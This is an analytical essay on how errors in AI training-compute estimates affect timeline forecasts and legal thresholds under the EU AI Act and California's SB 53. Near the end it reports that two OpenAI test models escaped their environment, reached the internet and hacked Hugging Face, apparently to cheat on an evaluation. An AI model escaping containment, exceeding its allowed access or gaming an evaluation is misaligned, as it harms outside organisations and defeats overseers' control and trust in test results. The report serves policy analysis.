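At 4.5-fold annual growth, a threefold error shifts the forecast date by about 0.7 years (log 3 / log 4.5), and a tenfold error shifts it by about 1.5 years. The shifts are smaller when growth is faster. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the same errors shift the date by about 5 and 10 months.

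Whether such an error moves the date at all depends on how the forecaster set the target. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov cut the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 by a factor of about four. A forecaster who had fixed the target in absolute terms, say at 10^30 FLOP, would have to move the date back by log 4 / log 15 years, or about six months, because the starting point is now lower. A forecaster who had reasoned that the ability needs 10,000 times the effective compute of Opus 4 would keep the same date, because the target falls by the same factor as the starting point.

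For the growth rate, the formula is:

years to target = log(gap) / (log of compute growth + log of efficiency growth)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency doubles each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 4 / log₁₀ 9 = 4 / 0.954 = 4.2 years. It takes 3.5 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 2.8 years if it grows sixfold.

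Newer rates change these results only slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. The table gives the years needed to close the same gap.

| Growth in training compute | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples | Efficiency grows sixfold |
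|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, the rate for chip sales | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4-fold | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 4.5-fold | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5-fold | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published rates of efficiency improvement: Epoch AI's estimate that the required compute halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a price-based estimate of threefold, and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast is 3.5 years at the slowest of these rates and 3.1 at the fastest. Controlled experiments give lower estimates of 1.9-fold and 2.1-fold, which lengthen the forecast to 4.1 and 3.9 years. Across all these published rates, the forecast therefore varies by about a year.

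A larger gap would spread the dates further apart. If the gap were twelve orders of magnitude and compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the choice between twofold and threefold annual efficiency growth would change the date by two years instead of eight months. Forecasters in 2020 faced a gap of about that size.

### How the growth trend is fitted

Epoch AI gets its growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of training compute against release date. The slope depends on which models go into the fit. For a 2025 comparison of Chinese and other developers, Epoch AI started with 2,361 models and removed those without a release date or compute estimate, two AlphaGo programs it treated as outliers, and models fine-tuned from existing ones. It then kept only models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at the time (the "rolling top 10"), and of those, only language and multimodal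 models. For developers outside China, 60 of 1,748 models remained.

The line through those 60 models rises 4.8-fold a year. Epoch AI also reported what other reasonable choices would have given:

| Choice | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Top 10 models, one straight line | 4.8-fold |
| Only the largest model at each date, since late 2021 | 4.2-fold |
| Line segments with as few as five models | 4.4-fold |
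| The model type that scored best on the fitting criterion | 4.3-fold |

With efficiency tripling every year and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the choice between 4.2-fold and 4.8-fold is worth about two months.

The selection rules could cause more error than the choice of trend line. A top-10 rule selects models by their estimated compute, so a model is more likely to be included if Epoch AI has overestimated its compute and more likely to be left out if Epoch AI has underestimated it. A constant bias of this kind would raise the trend line without changing its slope, but estimates for the largest models have become less certain as companies stopped publishing details, so the bias may have grown. If it grew from nothing to a factor of 1.5 over five years, it would raise the yearly growth factor by about 8%, for example from 4.6 to 5.

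Missing models can instead make growth look slower if they are among the largest. A model enters the database only when the public knows it exists, which may be long after training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models released in 2023, of which only 44 had a compute estimate. If the gaps among the largest models grew until the trend line was three times too low after five years, true growth of fivefold a year would look like fourfold.

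Epoch AI filled some of the gaps by imputing the compute of 11 closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It says that adding them did not noticeably change the result. This check does not cover models whose compute nobody has imputed.

The order of the filters matters too. Epoch AI ranked models of all kinds before it picked out language models, which removed most language models from before 2020, when they were still catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Picking out language models first would have included those years in the trend line and probably made it steeper.

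Epoch AI's published rate has changed little since then. It was 4.8-fold in the comparison, which used January 2025 data, and 4.6-fold in a May 2025 projection. It is now fivefold, based on the top five models. All three values are within the current interval of fourfold to sixfold, so the revisions have hardly affected forecasts.

A bigger worry is that the trend line may fit 2020 to 2025 better than 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and fivefold growth a year since then would put the largest run of December 2026 near 5 × 10^27. No developer has disclosed a run that large, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26. Either the largest runs are missing from the public record or growth has slowed, and we can't tell which from the database.

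### Why compute growth may slow

The fivefold rate combines several trends that may not last. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time for the leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth becomes 3.6-fold, which adds about six months to the 3.4-year forecast unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

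Spending is the next constraint on compute growth. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that the cost of hardware for the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, to $200 billion in 2030, and then by only 20% a year because of limits on power and chip manufacturing. It had lowered the investment figure in this median scenario because the first version implied too much electricity use in 2030. If spending grows 20% a year and chips improve at today's rate, training compute grows only 1.8-fold a year. With efficiency still tripling each year, each order of magnitude of effective compute would then take 16 months instead of 10.

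The leading companies have so far grown faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but notes that this can't continue once they use most of the world's chips. A company whose compute grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold doubles its share every year. At those rates, OpenAI, which had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 out of about 20 million sold, would need all the world's chips by the middle of 2029. Its largest training run could keep growing for longer if OpenAI gave that run a bigger share of its own chips.

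### Errors that cancel in the past but not in the future

If forecasters overestimate past compute growth and underestimate past efficiency growth by the same amount, the errors cancel in their description of overall progress. The split between the two still matters in a projection, because money and power limit compute growth while the pace of research sets efficiency growth.

Suppose two forecasters agree that effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. One thinks compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and the other thinks the reverse. The table shows how long each expects it to take to close a gap of four orders of magnitude.

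| What happens next | Compute 5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | Compute 3-fold, efficiency 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Compute growth falls to 2-fold | 5.1 years | 4.0 years |
| Efficiency research goes twice as fast | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Both of these changes | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |

Data on past performance can't show which of these two forecasters is right, yet their forecasts differ by more than a year if compute growth slows. Company disclosures of training compute are valuable to forecasters mainly because they can help show which is right. If Anthropic's compute has grown more slowly than outsiders thought, more of its progress came from research, and limits on power or money would slow that progress less.

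The table treats the two rates as independent, which they probably aren't, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research. On this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A shortage of chips would therefore slow efficiency research as well as training, and the second forecaster's advantage in the table would shrink.

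### Cotra's biological anchors

The best test of how input errors change forecast dates is a forecast old enough to check. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a report estimating when AI would have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed to train such a system from biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain. The largest anchor was 10^45 operations, a guess at the total performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history. Cotra then estimated when developers would be able to afford the weighted average of the anchors, and her median date was about 2050.

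*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the main error to Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200% a year. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, whose result is equivalent to 70% a year, and lowered it because she expected progress on narrow, well-defined tests to overstate progress toward something nobody had yet built. She had also said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

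The review draws on a report card by John Crox, which put effective compute growth at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. The effect of each correction follows from the formula, using the review's figure of about twelve orders of magnitude for the distance:

| Rates used | Effective compute growth | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with efficiency growth corrected to 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
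| Cotra's, with compute growth corrected to 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

This calculation is cruder than Cotra's own, which gave a later date, but the comparison is still valid. Correcting efficiency alone removes nine of the ten years.

The anchors drew most of the ridicule but affected the dates least. According to the review, the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working over hours to days, barely changes the dates. A tenfold error in the compute target shifts the forecast by about 1.8 years at the growth Cotra assumed and 1 year at the growth that occurred. Other assumptions about the target had larger effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* includes a reader's comment about Cotra's estimate that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. Dropping that penalty would have made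 the date 4.5 years earlier at the assumed growth rate.

Cotra tested the model's sensitivity and gave readers controls to change its inputs, but the model still put less than 10% probability on dates as early as today's typical forecasts. A sensitivity test covers only the values that its author considers possible. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's efficiency growth rate of 1.7-fold a year without lowering it, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22, which is still six years longer than at the corrected rates.

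Some critics noticed parts of this problem at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for efficiency and for the fall in compute prices instead of distributions that change over time. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model really depended on one or two inputs, mainly Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, and mentioned efficiency only in passing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. According to the review, no such shift has happened as of 2026, though his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks right.

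### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up AI research. As AI takes over more of the tasks in chip and software research, effective compute grows faster, which lets AI take over still more tasks. The key inputs are the compute needed for full automation and the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the work's main lessons, defines this end point as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

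Adding feedback from AI research brought the model's median date forward by about ten years, from 2053 to 2043 in Astral Codex Ten's account. Some readers thought that was too early, and Kannegieter, with Davidson's encouragement, published a review giving five arguments for later dates. But when Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, its date for human-level AI moved even earlier, to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date by more than adding the feedback had.

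Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, bases its compute requirement on the same kind of comparison with the brain and also includes the feedback from AI research. With its median settings, it gives 2034. Since all three models set their compute requirement this way, their dates differ mostly because of growth rates and how much automation helps research.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

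*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario's compute forecast implies that the world's chip stock grows 2.3-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's current figure of 2.5-fold for chip sales.

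Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario were advancing at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's automation of AI research would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it somewhat later because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow.

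The group behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, replaced its forecasting method in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on METR's time horizon instead of on the brain, the source Cotra and Davidson used. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The *AI Futures Model* relates this horizon to effective compute, then extends the relationship to estimate the effective compute at the horizon its builders think would let a company replace all its programmers. It then simulates when a leading company will reach that level, given its chips, staff, experiments and the help it gets from AI.

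The compute requirement is extrapolated from the performance of existing models, so a uniform error in the estimates of their compute largely cancels, as it did for the forecaster who measured the target from Opus 4. Errors in growth rates and in the shape of the extrapolated curve still affect the forecast date.

The new model's date for a superhuman coder, its strictest coding milestone, was December 2031, against January 2027 for the old model on comparable settings. AI Futures Project broke the five-year difference into its causes:

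| Cause | Years later |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full automation of coding | about 2 |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | about 1 |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 |

Only the second row is an error in the forecast of physical inputs, and it includes staff as well as chips. The largest row comes from two flaws in the old model, not from compute estimates. The model ignored the fact that software gains get harder to find, and it had a bug in how it interpolated AI's help between today's level and full automation. The bug accounted for half of the excess help the model attributed to AI systems at intermediate levels.

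The shape of the time horizon curve can matter as much as all of these together. AI Futures Project prefers a curve that grows faster than exponentially, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a plain exponential moves the date for replacing a company's programmers from 2029 to 2034. The date moves back to 2030 if the exponential uses the faster doubling time, about four months, seen since developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo also lists weaknesses in the horizon data. The people whose times set the scale were not equally skilled across tasks, and a quirk of the curve fitting can lower a model's measured horizon when the model improves.

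Eli Lifland, another of the model's builders, moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. His final distribution ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, a wider spread than any plausible error in training compute estimates could produce.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than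 three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Their response was to forecast a different milestone, an AI that would make human researchers unnecessary at a leading company, and to use several methods:

| Method | Date for the milestone |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
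| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this milestone would come before 2029. All the update's contributors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Three of the five methods use no estimate of training compute. New evidence about research speed moved the dates by a year or more.

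That evidence can be read in other ways, and choosing among them depends partly on inputs. Tadepalli points out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips for experiments, so AI's share of the speed-up would be below half. On Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when labour and research compute grow together. Applying that to METR's 80% leaves AI responsible for 44%, which would reduce the 1.7-fold speed-up to about 1.4-fold. The size of the speed-up would also depend on Anthropic continuing to expand its research compute.

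*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a second objection. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since agents were still weak, and the common explanation was large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause, a year later. If so, it was a one-time change, and a forecast in which AI keeps accelerating Anthropic's progress would give dates that are too early.

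Something similar applies to OpenAI's loss curve. If gw is right that a backlog of research and unused chips caused the 2026 bend, the bend was a one-time change in level that looked like a change in growth rate. Suppose effective compute had grown 100-fold over the past year instead of 15-fold. A forecaster who treats the extra growth as a one-off would keep the 15-fold rate and put a target four orders of magnitude away at 3.4 years. A forecaster who extends the 100-fold rate would put it at 2 years.

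Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the case for earlier dates but draws a weaker conclusion about runaway growth. He judges that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour, without a shortage of chips, rules out the view that compute already tightly limits research, but not the view that it will do so later. He replies to sceptics such as nostalgebraist that if AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, each unit of research effort must be yielding more than forecasters thought, which also strengthens the feedback from AI research.

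### How much of the spread comes from compute and efficiency

Changing one assumption at a time in the same worked example is one way to compare them. In that example, compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude closes in 3.4 years.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of today's largest run | 3 times higher or lower | 5 months either way |
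| Growth in training compute | 4-fold or 6-fold | 4 months later or 3 earlier |
| Growth in training compute | Falls to 2.5-fold, the rate for chip sales | 14 months later |
| Growth in efficiency | 2-fold or 6-fold | 7 months later or 8 earlier |
| Compute the ability requires | 100 times more or less | 20 months either way |
| Speed of efficiency research | Doubles because of AI | 12 months earlier |

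The first two rows reflect uncertainty about what developers have already done, which moves the forecast date by months, although most of the effort of estimating compute goes into it. A slowdown in compute growth could move the date by about a year, and it depends more on future investment and electricity than on anything in a database. The uncertainty in the fifth row is the hardest to reduce because nobody has built a system with the ability in question. The change of curve in the AI Futures Model moved the date by five years. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, the compute requirement would have to be about six orders of magnitude higher to move the date that far.

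The speed-up from AI may now be the most important of these assumptions, and it is poorly measured. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If effective compute as a whole sped up that much and stayed there, the 3.4 years would shrink to between 2.6 and 1.1 years. Self-reports of how much AI helps researchers range from about twofold to about fourfold, and METR (2026) notes that the reports containing them advise great caution. Under Greenblatt's formula, with research compute held fixed, twofold help makes research 1.5 times faster and fourfold help makes it 2.1 times faster. In the worked example, the target would then be 2.9 or 2.3 years away, respectively.

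The definition of the milestone can affect a forecast date more than anything in the table. According to AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Methods that ignore compute can also produce dates similar to those from compute-based models. The project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The project's compute-based model gave the same month for a superhuman coder, but the two milestones are very different and the match is probably a coincidence.

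## Deciding whether a model is above a legal threshold

Near a legal threshold, an error in a compute estimate can determine whether a law applies to a model, even if the same error would move a forecast date by only a few months. The developer has logs of its own training runs, so its error is small and comes mostly from choosing what to count. A regulator or researcher without those logs may know the total only to within a factor of 3 or 10, and can often give only a probability that the model is above the threshold.

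### The thresholds and their duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, and it classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also use other technical criteria to classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (Mondaq, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

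The AI Act lets the European Commission update the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission appears not to have done so. Its *General FAQ* gives 10^25, as does *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April (Ansari, 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model" with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short transparency report when they release the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

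New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. According to LaRoche (2026), *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, all three states require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, and those with over $500 million in revenue and models that took a lot of compute must also publish a safety framework. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

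President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute, and cloud companies to report clusters that were faster than 10^20 FLOP/s and had very fast links between machines. About 100,000 H100s running in BF16 reach that speed. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

The two laws with the clearest thresholds differ in what a developer has to tell anyone about its compute:

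| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| Deadline tied to crossing it | Notify the Commission within two weeks | None |
| Compute figure goes to the regulator | Yes, with the method used | Not required in the transparency report |
| Stated tolerance | 30% | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

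### The developer's own estimate

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they cross the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can forecast the total before training starts.

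A rule triggered only when a run crosses the threshold would work badly for the largest clusters. At 40% of their BF16 peak, 100,000 H100s do 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. In a 90-day run, they would pass the EU threshold on the third day and California's after 29 days. Two weeks after passing the EU threshold, the run would be less than a fifth complete.

Before training, the developer can use the operation count from its own plan. Suppose it intends to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

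6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer then plans reinforcement learning that takes a fifth as much compute, the total becomes 1.08 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts when the developer settles on that plan. A developer that adds training after release also has to keep the total up to date, because the extra compute can take the model over the threshold.

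PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the compute estimate and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. Under the July 2025 guidelines, providers may work from hardware records or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%, a tolerance that Mondaq's summary confirms. They must also keep records of their method.

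The 30% tolerance leaves ample room for error if utilisation is measured, but little if it is guessed. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's chip-hours and its measured utilisation of roughly 41% give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The count from parameters and tokens is 16% lower, well within the tolerance. With utilisation guessed at 50%, the chip-hours give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the count is 31% lower, just outside the tolerance.

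The 30% tolerance does not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider's estimate of 9 × 10^24 could be well within 30% of the true figure even if the model took 1.1 × 10^25. An estimate with this tolerance shows which side of the threshold a model is on only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.4 × 10^25. The tolerance also does not allow a provider to use different counting rules, which can change a total by more than 30%.

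SB 53 specifies neither a tolerance for error in compute estimates nor an approved method for making them. Under the law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that. Read literally, this means the model in the example above would not count as a frontier model until day 29, so an incident on day 20 would involve a frontier developer but no frontier model.

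Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If the company counts compute as SB 53 does, those models are outside California's definition, though many are probably above the EU line. SB 53 (text in AGORA) encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it. Anthropic may apply its safety framework to these models anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

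### What an outsider can conclude

An outsider with an estimate and an error range can calculate the chance that a model is above a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, the steps are:

1. Turn the 90% interval into a standard deviation. For an interval of a factor F either way, it is log₁₀ F / 1.645, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle.
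2. Find the distance from the estimate to the threshold, log₁₀(threshold / estimate), and divide it by the standard deviation.
3. Look up the share of a normal distribution that lies above the result.

Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 without a confidence label. The 10^26 threshold is log₁₀(1.52) = 0.18 orders of magnitude above that estimate. If the estimate had the Confident label, its standard deviation would be 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29 orders of magnitude. The threshold would then be 0.62 standard deviations above the estimate, and 27% of the distribution would be above the threshold.

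| Label | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance above 10^26 | Chance above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 27% | 99.8% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 38% | 91% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 42% | 82% |

When the central estimate of a model's compute is below 10^26, the probability that the true figure is above 10^26 rises towards 50% as the estimate becomes more uncertain. The rise comes from the added uncertainty and isn't evidence that the model is large.

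We can be 95% confident that a model is above or below a legal threshold only if the compute estimate differs from the threshold by at least the estimate's error factor. The table shows the range of estimates that are too close to the threshold to meet this condition. The developer's row treats the 30% tolerance as the maximum possible error.

| Error | Open question around 10^25 | Open question around 10^26 |
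|---|---|---|
| Developer, within 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Confident | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^27 |

To show with 95% confidence that a model is above California's threshold, an estimate labelled Likely or Speculative would have to be at least twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. For now, only a Confident estimate can show this, and only for the largest models.

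Applied to models from earlier sections, the same calculation gives:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Error assumed | Chance above 10^25 | Chance above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10 times | 53% | 6% |
| GPT-4, from its label | 2.1 × 10^25 | 31 times | 64% | 23% |
| GPT-4, accepting the reported cluster | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 times | 97% | Under 0.1% |
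| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 times | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 times | Over 99.9% | 73% |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3 times | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The developers' figures remove the remaining doubt about the open models: Llama 3.1 405B is between the two thresholds, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both. Mistral Large is so close to the EU threshold that no outside estimate could show whether it is above or below.

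The calculation also assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates of its models were too high, Nesov's by at least a factor of three. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 were double the true value, the 27% in the Confident row would fall to 5%. If legal counting rules include a quarter more compute than Epoch AI's total does, the 27% would rise to 39%. Each shift is about as large as the difference between a Confident and a Speculative label, and the label doesn't reflect either one.

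How much certainty an outsider needs depends on the decision. If the test is whether a model is more likely than not above the threshold, the label makes no difference, because all that matters is which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. A regulator choosing which companies to ask for records could reasonably ask when there is a 27% chance that a model is above the threshold. Anyone alleging that a company broke the law needs a much higher probability.

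According to Forlini's article, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in each of four categories. The Midas Project says OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks only for frontier models, so the allegation would probably fail for any of the three releases that took 10^26 operations or fewer to train. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for any of them.

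### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53's best-known failure to cover an AI incident had little to do with compute. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

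The threshold here is one of harm. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that exposed data and hurt nobody doesn't fit the first three, and the state evidently decided it didn't fit the fourth either.

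It therefore did not matter whether the two models had passed 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known. Under a law with a broader definition of an incident, that question would have had to be answered first. Compute had mattered earlier, when legislators decided what the law should cover. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the changes that the bill's backers made to meet objections. The backers excluded every model under the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

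European law applied more easily to the incident. OpenAI also reported it to the EU's AI Office, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report, though it may not in future cases.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a frontier model, this would repeat the problem of day 20, because the duty to monitor a model in training could begin only when the run passed 10^26 operations.

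California's own review came out on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and powers to shut down models in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build better AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours and that the state would license auditors.

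None of the proposals in either account would change the 10^26 threshold. But standards that actually applied to all AI companies would make the threshold matter less, since developers above and below it would have duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice that appeared a week before the review, treats which companies these laws should cover as an open question.

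One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This differs from a model's training compute because it would include compute used by AI agents that write code and run experiments for other projects. Even monthly disclosures would not show whether a particular model had passed 10^26.

### Replacing estimates with measurements

The simplest improvement is to require developers to report their compute totals. The EU already does, and Ansari believes the revoked US order showed that a government could run such a system. But Ansari also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported totals and have no independent technical way to verify them.

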